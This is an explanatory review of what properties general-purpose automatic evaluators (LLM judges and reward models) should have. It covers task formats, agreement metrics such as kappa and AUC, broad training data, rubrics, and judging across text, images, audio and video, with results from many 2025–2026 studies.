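# What properties should a general-purpose automatic evaluator of model outputs have?

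## What is a general-purpose evaluator, and which properties have researchers asked of it?

An automatic evaluator is a program that grades the output of an AI model. It may give an answer a score, pick the better of two answers, or point out a mistake. Developers use evaluators to rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), to choose among several candidate answers, to filter training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. People once did most of this grading, but one batch of training can need thousands of verdicts. Most evaluators are now language models themselves, and one that reads an output and states a verdict is usually called a judge. A general-purpose evaluator can do many of these jobs without being rebuilt for each one.

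Suppose a model is asked for the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. It works through the problem and answers 0.75. The judge receives the question, the response, the correct answer (3/4) and a page of instructions. For this kind of task, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instructs the judge to take the known answer as true, accept the same answer in another form, and compare only final answers. The judge writes a short explanation and then one letter, A for a match or B for a mismatch. The right verdict here is A, and it would still be A if the response had reached 0.75 by bad reasoning, so this method is suitable for checking answers but not for finding errors in a proof.

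Xu and colleagues at Salesforce define an evaluator as a function from an input x = (p, q, R) to an output y = (c, j). The protocol p states the task and criteria, q is the original question, R is the set of responses, c is a critique in ordinary language, and j is the judgment. A user who needs speed can ask for the judgment alone, which makes the output (∅, j). In the coin example, p is the page of instructions, R holds the model's response and the known answer, and j is the letter A.

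The protocol fixes what R contains and what form j takes. Xu and colleagues cover five cases.

| Task | Contents of R | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | two responses | which one is better |
| Single rating | one response | a whole number, for example 1 to 5 |
| Step-level evaluation | one response, cut into numbered steps | the number of the faulty step, or −1 if there is none |
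| Verification with a reference | a response and a reference answer | correct or incorrect |
| Verification without a reference | one response | correct or incorrect |

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes other forms, including pairwise comparisons that allow a tie or separate "both good" from "both bad", and multiple-choice tasks in which the judge selects, for example, every listed fact that a summary supports.

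Gu and colleagues report that judges agree with people more closely when they compare two outputs than when they score one. But a comparison with no option for a tie yields a winner even when both answers are wrong, and comparison cannot grade a single answer. It also requires many more judgments as the number of answers grows. Ranking sixteen answers takes 16 ratings, or 120 comparisons if every pair is compared.

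### What the evaluator receives besides the output

Suppose the output is an English translation of a German letter. The German letter is grounding material, which the output should be faithful to. A professional's translation of the letter is a reference answer, an output that somebody has accepted as good and that is used for comparison. An instruction to count wrong dates and sums of money as serious errors is part of a rubric, the list of criteria for judging the output.

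*Themis* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these in a formula: s, [a] = E(t, i, [r], [c]). The evaluator E takes a text t and the input i from which a model produced it, and returns a score s. Square brackets mark the optional parts, which are an analysis a, a reference r, and criteria c. Without r the evaluation is reference-free, and without c it judges general quality. A reference-free evaluator still receives the input, here the German letter, and can check the text against it.

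Grounding material differs by task. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, list the document for a summary, the image for a caption, the table or graph for a text that describes data, and the conversation so far for a reply. They call all of it "context". It is usually what the generating model saw, though some metrics for dialogue also look at what the other speaker said next, which the model could not have known. (The notation in this literature is a trap. The letter c stands for the critique in one of these papers, for the criteria in another and for the context in a third.)

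A rubric can settle cases on which careful graders would otherwise disagree. Xu and colleagues wrote one by hand for judging whether a function in a codebase is relevant to a user's request. It counts the function as relevant if somebody has to modify it to address the request, even if that change alone would not solve the problem. Without the last clause, two graders could reasonably give opposite answers about the same function.

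### Scalar and generative evaluators

Evaluators also differ in how they reach a verdict. A scalar reward model returns one number per output and no text. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. They often use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂, given the prompt x, at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If y₁ scores 2 points higher than y₂, the probability is about 0.88. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 3.1 therefore does not show by itself whether the answer is right.

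A generative reward model writes an analysis first and takes its verdict from that text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, place a semi-scalar type between scalar and generative models, which produces a critique and a separate number. They care most about whether evaluating the same input again helps. It doesn't with a scalar model, which returns the same number, but a generative model can write a different analysis each time, and the scores can be added up. Their evaluator, DeepSeek-GRM, rates responses from 1 to 10, so two responses that both get a 7 on one reading may have totals of 55 and 51 after eight.

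In September 2026, TypeSafe introduced a type that fits neither description well. Its decision model, Jev, takes a text and a question with a fixed form of answer (yes or no, a choice, or a score) and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Unlike a scalar reward model, it receives the question in words, so a user can change what it judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 such models with four generative judges. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is objectively correct, the decision models scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% when it answered immediately and 93.1% when it reasoned first.

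The gap seems to come from the reasoning rather than the design itself. Subramanian found that a general model with four billion parameters did about as well as Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, when both answered immediately. When the general model reasoned first, its JudgeBench score rose to 84.0%, 15.7 points above Kev-4B's, but it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 for Kev-4B.

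Four of the 14 decision models, including Jev, beat every generative judge on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.019 for Jev and 0.038 to 0.087 for the generative judges. Four other decision models did worse than every generative judge, with errors of 0.093 to 0.132. These results come from a single run of each model.

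### From word overlap to trained judges

The oldest metrics still in wide use, BLEU (2002) for translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. They take little compute and give repeatable results, but they give good paraphrases low scores. From about 2019 researchers turned to metrics built on pretrained language models, such as BERTScore, BARTScore and COMET, which is trained on human ratings of translations. These metrics can match different words with similar meanings, but users cannot have them score only coherence or tone. In 2023 researchers began to prompt large models such as GPT-4 with criteria in plain language, and found that the order and length of the responses affected the verdicts. Others trained smaller open models as evaluators, at first for one or two forms of verdict and later for many.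 Xu and colleagues trained their FARE evaluators on 2.5 million examples that span all five tasks in the table above.

Figures from Hu and colleagues suggest how much automatic evaluators had improved by 2024. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares how an evaluator and human raters rank texts and runs from −1 to 1. For summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.15 for ROUGE, 0.33 for BARTScore, 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for their own model, Themis. For stories, which can be continued well in many ways, it was 0 for ROUGE and 0.55 for Themis.

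Judges have improved a great deal since. On JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues measured GPT-4o (2024) at 50.3% and GPT-5 (2025) at 84.9%. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and required it to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Subramanian measured 94.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under a more lenient rule that averages the two orders.

### The published lists of properties

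In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) give one of the earlier lists of properties, for a judge called Auto-J. The first is generality, because real requests range from emails to code and seldom come with a reference answer. The second is flexibility, meaning that one evaluator should both compare two responses and grade a single response, since training a reward model requires comparisons and testing a finished system often requires grades. The third is interpretability, because they think an explanation makes a verdict more dependable and lets people take part in the evaluation.

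Hu and colleagues list four properties for Themis. Versatility means covering many text-generation tasks, independence means grading without a reference, flexibility means letting the user set the criteria, and interpretability means giving an analysis alongside the rating. They check seven earlier evaluators against this list. Auto-J fails on flexibility, even though that was one of the three aims set for Auto-J, because the two papers define the word differently.

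In the same check, G-Eval, a method of prompting GPT models with criteria, passes on all four properties and fails only in an extra column for open source. It gets the same marks whichever GPT model it runs on, but its correlation with human ratings of summaries is 0.41 with GPT-3.5 and 0.52 with GPT-4. The four properties describe what an evaluator can accept and return, so an evaluator could have all four and still be wrong most of the time.

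Later lists include accuracy. Liu and colleagues ask that a generalist reward model handle different kinds of input and give accurate rewards in various domains. They also ask that its rewards improve when it uses more computing power on a verdict, and that training teach it to use that computing power well. Xu and colleagues want an evaluator to cover many tasks and domains and to be accurate, robust and efficient. They rule out having the evaluator solve the problem first and then grade against its own solution, because a wrong solution can badly damage the verdict and because solving a problem is harder than checking an answer.

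| Property | Li and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many tasks or domains | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Several forms of verdict | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Criteria set by the user | no | yes | no | through the protocol |
| Works without a reference | yes | yes | assumed | yes, and writes none itself |
| Written reasons | yes | yes | part of the method | optional |
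| Accuracy | measured, not listed | measured, not listed | yes | yes |
| Robustness | measured, not listed | measured, not listed | not listed | yes |
| Low cost per verdict | not listed | not listed | not listed | yes |

Written reasons went from required in 2024 to optional in 2025, as evaluators moved into training loops where nobody reads the critiques. None of the four lists mentions images, sound or video, although Gu and colleagues' definition of a judge allows any type of input.

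Some of the requirements published in 2026 concern more than the evaluator itself. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing models in high-stakes fields, asks that the judge be at least as capable as the model it grades and come from a different model family, because models tend to favour outputs from their own family. Whether a judge meets these conditions depends on the model it grades, so a one-time certification would not cover them. *MERCI Cards* also acknowledges that a team may have to violate either condition for reasons of cost or availability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists validity and robustness to bias, along with two properties that appear only in a larger system. One is that different judges make different mistakes, without which a jury of judges adds little. The other is auditability, a record of how the software read each verdict and what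 it did when it could not read one.

I think the most serious omission in these lists concerns robustness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that robustness tests check whether a verdict stays the same when nothing important has changed. Themis's developers ran such a test by damaging one quality of a text, such as fluency, and checking that the ratings for other qualities barely changed. A judge that gives every text the same rating would pass perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of edits that alter the correct verdict after which the judge's verdict also changes. A judge that always gives the same rating has S = 1 and R = 0.

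They tried this with seven judges, which had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. A typical edit turns "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. With settings that kept S at 0.90 or higher, the judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict did not. Overclaiming is subtle and the edits were deliberately small, so I would expect a higher R for wrong answers in arithmetic. Some existing benchmarks come close to testing sensitivity. RM-Bench, for instance, pairs responses that differ in a small but critical detail.

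### Measures of agreement

Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from people or from known answers. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, an evaluator that accepts every answer is 80% accurate.

Two rates expose it. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. For the evaluator that accepts everything, both are 100%. Balanced accuracy averages the success on correct outputs with the success on incorrect ones:

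balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

That gives 50%, the same as a coin toss. An evaluator that accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers (90%) and 6 of the 20 incorrect ones (30%) has a balanced accuracy of 80%.

Computing these rates for an evaluator that returns scores requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can make the evaluator look better or worse. AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold) avoids this choice. It equals the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 9, 7 and 7, and two incorrect ones score 7 and 4. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs and ties in two, so AUC is (4 + 1) / 6, or about 0.83. For an evaluator that only accepts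 or rejects, AUC equals balanced accuracy. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an evaluator can have a perfect AUC even if all its scores are far too high.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same items, whether two people, two judges, or one of each. It asks how far their agreement exceeds what their habits would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

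Suppose two raters each label 80% of items "correct" and agree on 85% of items. If their labels were independent, both would choose "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and "incorrect" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, about 0.53. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different mixes of labels.

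Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction, when there are more than two raters or the scale is graded. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used it because two judges from different companies scored the same 100 completions on a graded scale from 0 to 10.

A separate property is whether a judge agrees with itself, both when asked the same question again and when the two responses swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measures these two kinds of consistency separately. One of its hypotheses, fixed before the tests on frontier models, was that at least one judge would score above 0.95 on repeatability and still show a position bias above 0.10.

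Kappa is zero or undefined when a rater gives every item the same label. If one rater calls everything "correct" and the other does so 80% of the time, they agree on 80% of items, chance agreement is also 80%, and kappa is zero. If both call everything "correct", the formula divides zero by zero. *MERCI Cards* requires the team to revise any criterion whose scores never vary, rather than count those scores as perfect agreement.

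## Can one evaluator handle many tasks and criteria?

Suppose an evaluator has learned to pick the more accurate of two news summaries. Asking it to compare two computer programs changes the task, asking it to grade a single summary from 1 to 5 changes the form of the verdict, and asking it which summary a ten-year-old would follow more easily changes the criterion. An evaluator can handle one of these changes and fail at the others, so a claim that it "generalises" means little unless we know what its training data left out.

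### Broad training data

The simplest remedy is to leave as little as possible out of the training data. Xu and colleagues trained FARE, in sizes of 8 and 20 billion parameters, on all five of the tasks described earlier. About 1.4 million of the 2.5 million training examples came from existing datasets, with labels from people or strong models. Those datasets had few verification examples, mostly compared chat responses, and lacked problems from newer and harder datasets, so Xu and colleagues made the remaining 1.1 million examples themselves, in two ways.

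In error injection, a program damages a correct output. For example, it can take a correct call to a weather tool and turn the number of days into text, add an argument the tool does not accept, or break the syntax. The original and damaged versions form a comparison with a known winner, and each version alone is a verification example.

Generate-then-grade starts from questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 20 responses per question from a pool of 12 models, marked each response right or wrong against the known answer, and built comparisons and verification examples from the results. They used six model families so that FARE's training data would include many styles of response.

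The finished data contain correct verdicts but usually no written reasoning that leads to them. FARE produces its own reasoning during training, in repeated rounds:

1. The current model receives a new batch of examples (50,000 for the smaller FARE, 250,000 for the larger) and writes four evaluations of each.
2. The training program discards evaluations with the wrong verdict and keeps one of the correct ones at random. If all four are wrong, it drops the example.
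3. The model trains on the evaluations that remain, starting with the examples it found easiest, and the next round begins with the updated model.

This takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning, and it doesn't train the model to imitate another model's writing. But the program checks only the verdict. When comparing two options, a model that guesses will get at least one of four verdicts right about 94% of the time, so some of the reasoning that FARE learns from may have little to do with the correct answer. FARE also learns nothing from examples that the model gets wrong all four times.

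Starting with easy examples raised the smaller model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution, from 53.4 to 58.0. It made almost no difference to pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues also removed the reasoning from 40% of the retained examples for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, so that both could learn to give a verdict without reasoning.

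The table compares the larger model with the model it started from, the best earlier specialised evaluator on each benchmark, and GPT-5. ReasoningJudgeBench, like JudgeBench, contains pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct. When2Call tests the choice between calling a tool, answering directly, asking a question and refusing.

| Evaluator | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
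| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20B (starting model) | 59.4 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| Best earlier specialised evaluator | 60.0 | 46.5 | 56.0 | 78.3 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 57.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

FARE-20B beats specialised evaluators with 70 billion parameters or more, and it roughly equals GPT-5 on ProcessBench and When2Call. It is more than 20 points behind GPT-5 on the two benchmarks of general reasoning. This pattern fits FARE's training data, in which all the step-level examples are mathematical, like ProcessBench, and the tool-use examples include preference pairs released with When2Call. Part of the gap may also come from the amount of reasoning, since GPT-5 ran at its default medium setting and FARE is designed to reason briefly.

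Other results support this. Single ratings are the smallest part of FARE-20B's training data, and its average correlation with human ratings on two chat benchmarks is 0.63, lower than that of GPT-4o (0.67) and LMUnit-70B, a specialised evaluator (0.70). Xu and colleagues also had FARE-20B choose among ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.7% to 53.5%, and FARE-20B's choices raised it to 50.8%, about nine tenths of the possible gain. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it achieved only about two fifths of the possible gain.

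A small evaluator that covers many tasks can do worse on one of them than a specialist. ActPRM, a seven-billion-parameter model that only scores mathematical steps, gets 76.0 on ProcessBench, while the broader FARE-8B gets 63.5. But a broad evaluator can be a good starting point for a narrow one. On judging the quality of software tests, FARE-20B scored 11.7 points above gpt-oss-20B, and further training on just 15,000 coding comparisons added another 10.5 points.

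Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, also relied on broad data, but they paid more attention to how users phrase a request for judgment. They collected judging prompts from many public evaluation sets and substituted them for the original prompts in their training examples. They also had a newer model rewrite old judgments, and kept only those that matched the human labels. Their model with seven billion parameters averaged 72.1 on four judge benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the model it started from and 71.9 for Qwen3-235B, which is more than 30 times larger. (The JudgeBench figures in this paper and in Xu and colleagues' are not comparable. The earlier CompassJudger-1-32B scores 62.3 in one and 54.6 in the other.)

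Zhang, Cao and colleagues then added a sentence to the judging prompt telling the judge to favour the more detailed response if both were correct and complete. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, the accuracy of the rival judge RISE-32B fell by 10.67%, while that of CompassJudger-2 changed less. This is a useful test of whether a judge keeps its verdicts when the prompt changes, but because the correct labels stayed the same, it does not test whether the judge would follow a new criterion that should change them.

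### New forms of verdict

FARE was trained on all five of its verdict formats, so its scores do not show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this more directly. It trained judges to answer yes-or-no questions about a single image, such as whether it was safe, then tested them on choosing the better of two images on the same questions.

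The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, did badly on pairs even though it had learned the underlying questions. The judge trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote out its reasoning, adapted much better. The paper attributes this to the reasoning, suggesting that it teaches a judge what "safe" means rather than how a prompt is laid out. But the judges differed in both training method and reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

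When developers know which forms of evaluation they will need, including them in training seems safer, as Xu and colleagues did. A judge that only grades single answers can produce comparisons without transfer if a program compares its grades for the two answers and picks the answer with the higher one. However, coarse scales will give many ties.

### Criteria absent from training

Users can always invent new criteria, so criteria are harder to list in advance than forms of verdict. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) formalizes this problem for essay scoring. Each rubric r defines a function f_r that assigns every essay a level. A model trains on some rubrics and must then approximate the function for a new one. In the hardest setting, the essays are also new. A general measure of essay quality is not enough, because the same essay can deserve a high level under one rubric and a low level under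 another.

Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *UFEval*. They collected 112 aspects of quality and arranged them in a tree with "overall" at the root. One branch holds universal aspects, which depend on the medium, such as fluency for text, and the other holds task-specific aspects, such as how engaging a story is. They used this tree to build FRABench, a dataset of 60,400 pairs of responses with 325,000 labels, each for a single aspect. The pairs come from 28 sub-tasks in writing, image understanding, image generation, and responses that mix text with images. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels.

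UFEval, a seven-billion-parameter model, was trained on 18 sub-tasks and tested on 10 others, which included 27 task-specific aspects absent from its training. Measured against human labels for text, UFEval was 79.0% accurate on familiar aspects and 78.3% on new ones, compared with 50.9% and 49.1% for its base model and 84.0% and 83.2% for GPT-4o. For image generation, UFEval scored 62.1% on familiar aspects and 66.1% on new ones. For the other two categories, the published human-agreement figures are identical for familiar and new aspects in every model, so they can't be used to compare performance on the two.

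Almost all of the improvement on text therefore carried over to new aspects, though the reason is less clear. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the connections between aspects, since engagement, naturalness and creativity have much in common. But a response that is better in one respect is often better in others, so a judge could also score well on a new aspect by choosing the response it rates higher overall. Testing the judge on pairs in which one response wins on the new aspect but loses on most others would distinguish these explanations.

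UFEval also learned some of the labeling tendencies of GPT-4o, its teacher model. On familiar aspects of image understanding, it agreed with GPT-4o's labels 90.4% of the time and with people 80.9% of the time.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether learning one task helps with another. On WildVision, a benchmark of human preferences about answers to questions on images, a version trained only on image understanding was 60.1% accurate, excluding ties. Adding image-generation data raised this to 67.9%, and the full mixture reached 68.6%. Adding a task also adds training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from shared skills. But on the hallucination part of VLRewardBench, which concerns claims that an image does not support, the score fell from 62.8% for the original model to 57.7% for the fully trained one.

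### Changing the criterion without retraining

How easily a user can change the criteria depends on where the evaluator stores them. *SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds 42 dimensions of quality into its evaluator. For each question, the evaluator selects the relevant dimensions, scores the response on each, and adds up the scores with weights that also depend on the question. It can give more weight to originality for a poem and to accuracy for a medical answer. But the number of dimensions is fixed in its output layers, so a user who wants to add another dimension has to retrain those layers.

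If the rubric is part of the text the evaluator reads, changing the criterion only requires editing that text. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each dimension separately, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses atomic rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, marks a response pass or fail on each of a task's 15 criteria, seeing only one criterion at a time, and a formula combines the results. Replacing a criterion about incentives with one about tax law requires no change to the model, though its verdict on the new criterion may not be sound.

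### Who writes the rubric

Writing a rubric for each new task takes expert time, so many systems ask a model to write one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of responses. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. Each judge compared the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

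| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with the models' own. FARE-20B scored 54.5% without a rubric, so broad training did not solve the problem either. The test pairs were chosen to mislead judges, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. Even with human rubrics, about 15% of verdicts were wrong, partly because judges chose responses they had already found to fail an essential criterion.

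One user in RubricBench asks about the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that invents a rate of 3%. Writing more criteria did not help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, just two human criteria per task gave 75.4% accuracy, and eight gave 85.3%.

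Later work suggests that models can do much better if they learn which criteria separate good responses from tempting bad ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, showed a model pairs of responses with a known preference and asked which criterion would tell them apart. They collected the answers in a shared bank, then kept adding criteria for the pairs that the bank still got wrong or barely right. For a new request x, a small network selects six criteria before anyone has seen a response. The system then compares responses a and b with

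F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to the request, wᵢ is its learned importance, and zᵢ is the judge's score on that criterion, from −1.25 to 1.25. If F is positive, a wins. Suppose one criterion has a combined weight of 0.5 and strongly favours a (z = 1.25), while another has a weight of 0.2 and slightly favours b (z = −0.25). Then F is 0.625 − 0.05 = 0.575, so a wins.

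With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% when the judge used its own rubrics and 83.1% when it used human ones. Using a stronger model alone did not close the gap, as GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3% with its own rubrics. Human rubrics still did better on safety questions, scoring 92.5% compared with 83.8% for this method. Sun and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, which is also the source of some RubricBench pairs. They removed examples with overlapping text, but the remaining ones may still resemble the test more than a new user's requests would.

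A trained rubric writer can also help judges it was not trained with. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a rubric writer alongside a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, and gave the writer's rubrics to Qwen3-8B. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of response preferences, Qwen3-8B scored 62.4% with these rubrics and 39.7% with rubrics from an untrained writer. *GenRubric* (2026) found that its trained rubric writers beat the models they started from at every size, and this held when a different model applied the rubrics.

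In specialised work, choosing among criteria may be harder than thinking of them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write criteria for checking legal documents in company acquisitions. On four test tasks, the full list covered 87.6% of the criteria in lawyers' rubrics. The system then ranked the list without seeing those rubrics, and its top 60 criteria covered only 34.9%. A different 60 would have covered the full 87.6%. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled others on the list, which tends to select near-duplicates, so a better rule might recover much of the loss. The study used only four tasks, and a model rather than a lawyer decided which criteria matched.

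### General judges in 2026

Several comparisons from 2026 suggest that training a model to judge does not reliably make it better at judging than a good general-purpose model. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges did not consistently beat general models on four benchmarks. On JudgeBench, for example, the general Llama-3.3-70B scored 63.1%, while the smaller, specialised DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 56.5%. The paper also found that most specialised judges favoured a response because of its position. Its own compact judge, which evaluates a case from several perspectives before deciding, had the best average rank.

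*RankJudge* (2026) compared only general-purpose models, on conversations with several turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, 92 rating points ahead of GPT-5.5. The ranking changed little across subjects, which is some evidence that skill at judging carries over between tasks. However, GPT-5.5 had generated and checked the test material, and it strongly preferred its own output. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, so the most capable model in a family is not always its best judge.

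The strongest general-purpose models now score well above the open specialised judges on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 5.5's score in Subramanian's test is about 30 points above FARE-20B's, although Subramanian used the more lenient scoring rule. Specialised judges still make sense for teams that need millions of verdicts on their own hardware. FARE-20B, for example, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes.

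## Can one evaluator judge text, images, sound and video?

A list of supported file types shows which media an evaluator accepts, but not whether it uses them in its verdict. Suppose an evaluator has to decide which of two voice assistants was more patient with a caller. It needs the recordings to compare tone, since transcripts contain only the words. Even with the recordings, it may still decide from the words alone.

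Many general models cannot process all of these media. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) sent five models 893 requests containing various combinations of text, images, sound, video and documents. Claude Opus 4.6 could not process the input in 37.0% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.0%. Developers often work around such limits by giving the judge a transcript instead of speech, a few frames instead of a video, or several still views instead of a 3D object. But a transcript leaves out tone, and a few frames leave out most of the movement.

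Some criteria mean much the same in every medium. If a user asks for three dogs, a judge can count them in a story or in a picture. Other criteria, such as whether a movement in a video is smooth or a voice sounds sarcastic, apply to only one or two media. A judge cannot learn these from text alone, because text doesn't contain motion or sound.

### A benchmark with five media

UFEval, the evaluator trained on a tree of quality aspects, covers only text and images. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader benchmark that adds video, audio and 3D objects, with 3,725 pairs of outputs across nine tasks. Each pair comes with a prompt and a criterion in plain language, and the judge must say which output is better by that criterion. Three people labelled every item. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and then another 15% for conflicting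 labels, so the remaining items are probably clearer than the comparisons a judge would meet in ordinary use.

They scored judges in two ways. The first leaves out items that people labelled as ties, so random guessing scores 50%. The second includes them and lets the judge answer "tie", so random guessing scores about 33%. The table shows the average accuracy of 35 existing models, except on the two tasks with audio, where the average is over six models.

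| Task | Ties excluded | Ties included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from a text prompt | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Text about an image | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| Text about a video | 73.8% | 63.0% |
| Text about a sound clip | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Image from text | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| Video from text | 66.6% | 55.6% |
| Audio from text | 52.6% | 34.8% |
| 3D object from text | 63.5% | 54.0% |
| Edited image | 58.1% | 48.6% |

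The average judge did little better than guessing on generated audio. The low averages for 3D objects and edited images are due more to the weaker models in the sample. With ties excluded, GPT-4o scored 77.7% on 3D objects and 73.9% on edited images, but 53.3% on generated audio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge overall with ties included, at 66.5%, and scored 76.7% with ties excluded. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

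### Learning to judge one medium from another

Jin and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model. Its 317,000 training pairs came from four types of task: answering in text, answering questions about images, generating images and generating videos. The model had already learned to process sound during its original training. They updated only the language part and the part that produces the score, leaving the image and sound encoders unchanged.

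The next table shows its accuracy, with ties included, on the five task types absent from this training. The middle columns show versions trained on only part of the data.

| Task | Before training | Text answers only | Image and video generation only | All four types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text about a video | 61.0% | 66.4% | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| Text about a sound clip | 60.5% | 69.8% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
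| Audio from text | 21.9% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 64.0% |
| 3D object from text | 37.1% | 49.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Edited image | 39.3% | 54.2% | 60.3% | 59.0% |

Training on judging text answers improved the model's judgments of text answers about sound almost as much as training on the full mixture did. For 3D objects, training on judging generated images and videos provided nearly all of the gain, probably because the model received each object as a set of still images. Training seems to transfer best between tasks that involve judging the same kind of output.

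Part of the gain comes from how Jin and colleagues scored ties. The untrained model had to output "tie" explicitly. The trained model only returned scores, and the researchers counted two outputs as tied when their scores were close enough, using whichever cutoff gave the highest accuracy. With ties excluded, the gain on generated audio is smaller, from 54.8% to 66.4%, but the gain on 3D objects is still large, from 54.9% to 77.7%.

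In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) used far less training data, none of it images. They used about 1,000 written evaluations of text answers, each with its reasoning, to train a model that could already process images. They kept only evaluations whose scores matched GPT-4o's, and preferred those with long reasoning. They tested the model on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgments on 14 tasks with images.

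Training on text raised the judge's accuracy on comparisons without ties from 42.5% to 65.5%. LLaVA-Critic, a judge of the same size trained on 113,000 evaluations with images, scored 68.9%. On single ratings, the text-trained judge correlated slightly better with people than LLaVA-Critic did (0.33 versus 0.31). The original model's accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a verdict at all.

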